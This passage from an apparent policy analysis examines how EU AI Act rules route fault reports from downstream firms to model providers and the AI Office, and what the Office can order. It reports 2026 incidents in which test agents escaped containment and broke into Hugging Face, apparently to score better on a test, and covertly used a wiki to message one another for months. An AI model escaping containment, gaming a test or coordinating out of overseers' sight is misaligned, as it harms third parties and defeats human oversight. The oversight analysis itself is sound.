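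The error can be large. Suppose a reseller handles 50 million requests to the Californian model each day. If the provider assumes that 6% concern health, as in the ChatGPT study, it will estimate 3 million health requests. But if the reseller's customers include a few large health companies and the true share is 30%, there are 15 million. The provider's estimate of harm from bad medical answers would then be too low by a factor of five, however carefully it had measured the model's error rate.

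### A wrong answer in a health app

In this invented example, a firm in Vienna runs an app that answers everyday questions about symptoms and medicines. It buys access to the Californian model through the cloud company, which runs the model on its own computers. The developer releases a new version, and the cloud company moves its customers to it. The new version sometimes generates the false answer that people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely add ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding.

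The app receives 50 such questions a day and now answers 10% of them wrongly, so it gives five dangerous answers a day. Its makers present it as general wellness information, not as a medical device, and it is not high-risk under the Act.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | Duty under the Act to tell someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new version goes live | The Vienna firm, from the release notes | The developer must update its documentation under Article 53(1)(b) |
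| 12 | A man in Graz follows the advice and needs hospital treatment | His doctors, who have not heard of the app | None |
| 30 | His daughter complains, and the firm finds about 150 similar answers | The Vienna firm | None |
| 31 | The firm blocks the topic and sends the cloud company a support request | The cloud company | None |
| 58 | A newspaper publishes the story | The developer | The developer must report to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c) |

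The man in Graz uses the app privately, so he is not a deployer. Even if the app were high-risk, Article 26(5) would not require him to report problems to the firm. For a consumer app, the firm depends on complaints and its own logs to learn of them.

The firm acts responsibly and protects its own users within a day. But suppose 40 other products built on the model each receive the same number of these questions and make the same mistake, for a total of 200 dangerous answers a day. If the developer needs three days to correct the model after it learns of the fault, the other products give another 6,000 dangerous answers between day 31 and day 61. If the support request had reached the developer on day 31, they would have given only 600. Forwarding the request would have prevented the other 5,400, but no company had a duty to forward it.

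The developer might have known earlier, from its own tests, that the new version did worse on drug interactions. If so, its duty to explain the model's limitations arguably required it to tell firms that build on the model. Annex XII does not list such a result, and Article 53 does not require those tests. The Vienna firm could have tested the new version before using it, provided the cloud company gave notice of the change.

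Even after the developer learns of the fault, it doesn't have the conversations in which the fault appeared. It can ask its model the same question, but the fault may appear only with the Vienna firm's instructions. An incident report under the Code should include the inputs that led to the harmful output, and a signatory that doesn't have them records that they are missing. The developer also can't write to the other 40 firms, because the cloud company has the customer list. It can correct its public documentation and ask the cloud company to install the new version and alert its customers.

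If the app were a regulated medical device that needed outside certification, it would be high-risk from August 2028. The firm would then need a written agreement with its model supplier under Article 25(4) and a monitoring system under Article 72. A clinic that used the app with its patients would be a deployer and would have to inform the firm of the bleeding immediately. But according to Osborne Clarke's account of Article 73(10), makers of medical devices have to report under the AI Act only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The firm would therefore report the bleeding under medical device law, and it would still have no duty to tell the developer.

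### Privacy and trade secrets

The Vienna firm could not simply send its logs to California. They contain health data, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, and the Omnibus confirms that this law still applies. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended that permission to others, including model providers. One condition is that nobody else may receive or access the data. A hiring firm could check its own results for ethnic bias under this permission, but it could not send applicants' records to the model provider for a joint analysis.

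This prevents less than companies might claim. Without identifying any patient, the Vienna firm could report that about 150 of 1,500 answers on warfarin have been wrong since the update, and attach an invented question that reproduces the fault. The Rotterdam firm could send shortlisting rates instead of CVs. Totals are often more useful than individual records for estimating harm across a population.

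Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle when the two companies compete. If the Californian company sells its own hiring tool, the Rotterdam firm has reason not to explain how its product works. It could share shortlisting rates without revealing much about the product, but sharing the full instructions might give away far more. A contract could forbid the provider from using such reports for anything except safety, much as the Code already does for independent evaluators' results.

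### Ways to close the gap

The easiest improvements need no new law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. The template could include a line for telling the model provider about faults that seem to come from the model, and the Commission could repeat that line in the voluntary terms for supply agreements. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, where the Commission could explain what "limitations" means in Article 53. Such guidance would mainly help with high-risk products, so most of it would not cover the Vienna app.

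The Commission can amend Annex XII by delegated act in light of technological developments. It could add known failure modes and the evaluation results most relevant to integration, following the wording the legislators have just used for AI systems. Providers would have to decide which faults matter to thousands of different products, and some would publish so many warnings that nobody would read them. They would also need to leave out details that help attackers. The change is worthwhile despite these problems, because the firms that receive the documentation have to build safe products with it.

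A duty to report faults to the model provider would probably require an amendment to the Act. It would have closed the gap in the Vienna case, but it could become expensive. If 10,000 business customers each sent one report a month and each report took half an hour to read, the provider would need about 30 full-time staff to read them. Small firms would also have to judge whether an error came from the model or from their own instructions, and they often cannot tell. Limiting the duty to serious incidents in which the firm suspects the model would remove most of the burden, but it would also exclude harms such as the hiring bias, where each case is too small to count as an incident.

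For those harms, the provider mostly needs to know how many businesses use the model, in which sectors and roughly how heavily. Resellers could share this information without passing on any conversations. They already collect much of it for billing and could ask new customers for their sector at sign-up. The obstacle is commercial, because large cloud companies often develop their own models and may not want to show a rival where its customers are. The provider can still ask for these figures when it negotiates the contract, and it needs no amendment to do so. If it never asks, it will find it hard to argue that its monitoring is "appropriate".

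When people download a model's weights, the provider has no contract to renegotiate with them and no reseller to ask for information. It could invite users to register voluntarily so that it can send them safety notices, but people who plan to misuse the model won't sign up. Compulsory registration would reach more of the other users, but it would reduce the privacy and independence that lead hospitals and researchers to choose open models.

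## What the AI Office sees and can order

Article 88 gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce Chapter V. The Commission exercises this power through the AI Office, which can question every model provider. A provider knows little about products built on its rivals' models, and firms further down the value chain usually know less. The Office is therefore better placed than any company to notice if several advanced models are likely to fail in the same way.

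### What reaches the Office

The Act and the Code give the Office five main sources of information.

| Source | Who sends it | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Provider whose model crosses the compute threshold | Within two weeks | Shows that a model exists, not how people use it |
| Model Report (the Code) | Signatories of the safety chapter | By the time of release, then with updates | Other providers need not write one |
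| Serious-incident report (Article 55(1)(c)) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The provider has to find out first |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | When the panel suspects a risk | The panel sees only part of the evidence |
| Complaint (Article 89) | Downstream provider | At any time | The firm must allege a breach of the Act |

Every provider of a model with systemic risk must submit notifications and incident reports, but Model Reports are not compulsory. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Office may have to request the equivalent information from Meta, and to do that it needs to know what to ask for.

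The scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf.

A downstream provider that complains has to set out the facts and the rule it thinks the model provider broke. The Vienna firm in the warfarin example could complain that the developer had not explained the model's limitations. If the developer had complied with the Act, the firm would have no grounds for a complaint, even though the model gave dangerous answers.

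The Office now has an online channel for these complaints. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two others. Anyone can use the public complaint tool to report a suspected breach within the Office's exclusive remit, and people who work with AI providers can use the whistleblower tool. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower tool in 2025, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The tool may matter most for unreleased models, because often only the developer's staff know what those models have done.

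### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

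The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days. The Code sets deadlines for a signatory's first report, which depend on the consequences of its model's involvement in the incident.

| Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
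| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code's reporting deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. In the warfarin example, the developer learned of the harm only on day 58, so a report on day 73 would still meet the deadline, even though the man in Graz needed hospital treatment two months earlier.

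The Act requires model providers to report serious incidents but defines these only for AI systems. This makes little difference when a chatbot causes harm, since a chatbot is a system. But the definition does not clearly cover the theft of a model's weights, which might be extremely dangerous even though no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet. The Code does cover such thefts, so a signatory has a firmer duty to report them than a company that did not sign.

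Makers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under Article 73 to report incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred, normally within 15 days. That authority must notify the Commission immediately. The Office could therefore hear about faults in products whose makers never contacted the model provider. But the duty will not apply until the high-risk rules do, in December 2027 at the earliest. National authorities are also behind schedule. Only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission about their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

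The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would further limit what reaches the Office. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a company would have to report a violation of fundamental rights only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale; one example is discriminatory recruitment software. The Rotterdam firm would therefore have to report the bias in its hiring product after finding it, because it can see the results from all 2,000 employers.

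Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft concentrates on single failures by single AI agents and misses effects that accumulate or cascade. The recruitment example partly answers this objection, since one product's decisions can add up to a large-scale violation. The objection is stronger when harm is spread over many products. If 40 small hiring firms each sold a slightly biased product, each might fall below the threshold, and the Office would then receive no reports about a fault that affected as many people as the Rotterdam firm's.

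### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Arnold and Llerena write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

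It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the model is on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover the incident because of this exemption. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model.

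There are two good replies. First, the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market, and Sol was already OpenAI's flagship. Second, if the unreleased model came from the same large pre-training run as a released one, the Commission's Guidelines would count both as a single model that was already on the market.

A third reply is weaker. Under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep this test contained.

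The incident also had to be serious enough to require a report. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the damage to property was too small to count under the Act. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report. If OpenAI learned on 16 July that its agents were involved, the Code's five-day reporting period ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI made its public statement.

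Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because if the unreleased model had acted alone and come from a separate pre-training run, OpenAI would have had a strong case for not reporting the incident. Under a law meant to deal with loss of control, the duty to report should not depend on which models took part in a test.

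Accounts also differ on how the Commission found out. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post" and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and did not tell Parliament. The official's statement answers the charge that the Office was uninformed, but it does not show that the Office would have learned of the break-in if OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it.

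The Commission has learned of other incidents in different ways:

| Incident in 2026 | What the Commission received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Private notice before publication, according to the official |
| An Anthropic model gains unauthorised access to three organisations | Private notice before publication, according to the official |
| OpenAI's agents take over a disused German-language wiki | A formal incident report, on a date the Commission would not disclose |
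| OpenAI's agents attack RubyGems, which distributes software packages | No formal report as of September, although the Office knew of the attack |

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents used the site for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. The Next Web points out that none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies because nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, even though a regulator would want to know about agents secretly coordinating for two months.

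US state laws have the same problem. Arnold and Llerena report that in California, New York and Illinois, three of the four types of incident that developers must report require actual harm. They would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. That test suits the wiki case much better. It would produce more reports, many of them about minor events, so they suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events. The Code already mentions near misses as a possible reason to update a Model Report, but a developer may not have a report for a model it never releases.

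### What the Office can order

Lawfare describes three powers that the Office can use in ascending order: it can demand information, evaluate a model and order changes.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 allows the Office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or even to the source code. The Office can do this if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The second ground does not require any suspicion that the provider has broken the law.

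Article 93 provides for three kinds of order. The Commission can require a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first of these does not mention Article 55. Suppose the Californian company has tested its model thoroughly but never estimated how many people in the Union the model's hiring bias affects. Even if Article 55 requires that estimate, Article 93 does not expressly allow the Office to order the company to produce it. The Office could ask for the figures under Article 91 or fine the company for breaching Article 55. It could order mitigation only after evaluating the model itself and finding a serious concern. The powers are therefore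 better suited to a dangerous capability, which the Office can find by testing, than to an incomplete assessment of effects on the population.

Before using Article 93, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider may offer commitments at that stage, which the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is likely to be faster than a contested order, though it gives the provider some influence over the remedy.

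Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

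The July 2026 amendment did not change these powers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The amendment widened only the Office's authority over AI *systems*, which now extends to companies in the model provider's corporate group. If the Californian company's Irish subsidiary sold a hiring tool built on the parent's model, the Office could examine the model and the tool together. It has no such authority over the independent Rotterdam firm, so it can see the most about products that model providers sell themselves.

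### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission said that one set of questions covered safety and security and the other copyright and transparency.

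The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Those providers may include the companies whose agents had caused the trouble.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On the 11th, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

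The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) states that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

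Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

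The answers to the questions about monitoring use could include the information a provider needs to estimate effects across the Union. The other topics the Commission has publicly described mostly concern security and control, an understandable priority after a summer in which agents escaped. They do not include discrimination or false information, which a provider may also have to assess under Article 55, so nobody yet knows how the Office would treat a company that had ignored those harms.

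Critics think the Office has been too slow. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Before the powers took effect, an association of small technology companies complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident had been "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU answers that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans (Digital Journal, 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

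The criticism was partly unfair in July, because the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. It has since moved from general requests to specific questions in about three months. But it has not announced a fine or a mitigation order, so the threat of either remains untested.

### How many people do the work

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended a staff of 100 for the Office's AI Safety unit and 200 in total for implementing the Act. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI safety team had 38 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for what it calls the evaluation unit, and other reports give about 40. These figures probably all refer to the same unit, which would then have well under half the recommended staff.

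The Office as a whole had 145 staff, but comparing that figure with the recommended 200 is less reliable because the Office also promotes AI research and adoption. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people.

With 15 providers to supervise, 38 people would be about two and a half per provider. Each provider may have several models, each with a long Model Report, and the team also has to deal with alerts and incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense for risks such as cyberattacks. It would leave less time for a cheaper model that is no longer among the most capable but is used in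 thousands of products.

The Office can leave much of the testing to others. Article 92 allows it to hire outside experts, and according to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. The Office's own staff still have to compare the results and decide what to do.

### Failures that several models share

Those comparisons matter because individually accurate assessments can still misrepresent the combined risk. Suppose five providers each estimate a 3% chance that someone will bypass their model's safeguards against cyber misuse in the coming year, and each considers that acceptable. If the weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.03^5, or about one in 41 million. If the companies trained their safeguards in similar ways and a method that works on one works on all, the chance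 is 3%.

Each Model Report could give the correct figure for its own model without showing whether different providers' models fail at the same time. If they do, a bank that keeps a second provider's model as a backup, for instance, would lose both at once.

The Office could find this out because it can read all the signatories' reports and look for safeguards that rely on the same technique. It could then use Article 92 to try the same attack on all five models. The Office could also use an incident at one company to decide what to test at the others. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* similarly argues that evaluations, documentation and incident reports are more useful as a connected pipeline than as separate tasks.

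Comparing the reports will be difficult, because each company defines its own risk tiers and may express probability in words. "Unlikely" may mean 3% in one report and 15% in another. The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. The Office would partly solve both problems by running the same tests on every model.

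Testing would not show the Office how many people a shared fault affects. Article 91 allows the Office to question the provider of the model concerned, but not the cloud company that resells access or the employers that use the finished product. If the Californian company does not know that 2,000 employers rank applicants with its model, it cannot tell the Office. The Office can combine what providers know, but five incomplete answers may still leave out most of the use.

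It is also unclear what the Office could order if the danger came from several models together. In the earlier example of five equally biased hiring models, each provider would say that its share of the harm was too small to justify an order. The Office could reply that the combined effect counts, because Article 3(65) uses the plural "models", and require each provider to make the same correction. That reading is reasonable, but Article 93 provides for orders to individual providers, and a court might want proof that each model poses a systemic risk by itself.

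Articles 88 to 93 do not require the Office to assess the combined risk. According to Uuk, the nearest equivalent so far to the Digital Services Act's yearly report on platforms is a review of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research that the Office presented to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November.

The Office could turn that review into a regular public report without changing the law, provided it left out trade secrets and details useful to attackers. The Office could also use what the Commission learns from platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose work Uuk summarises, recommends that the Office and the team enforcing the Digital Services Act connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT as a search engine would be a good place to start, because it should contain information about users that a Model Report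 may lack.
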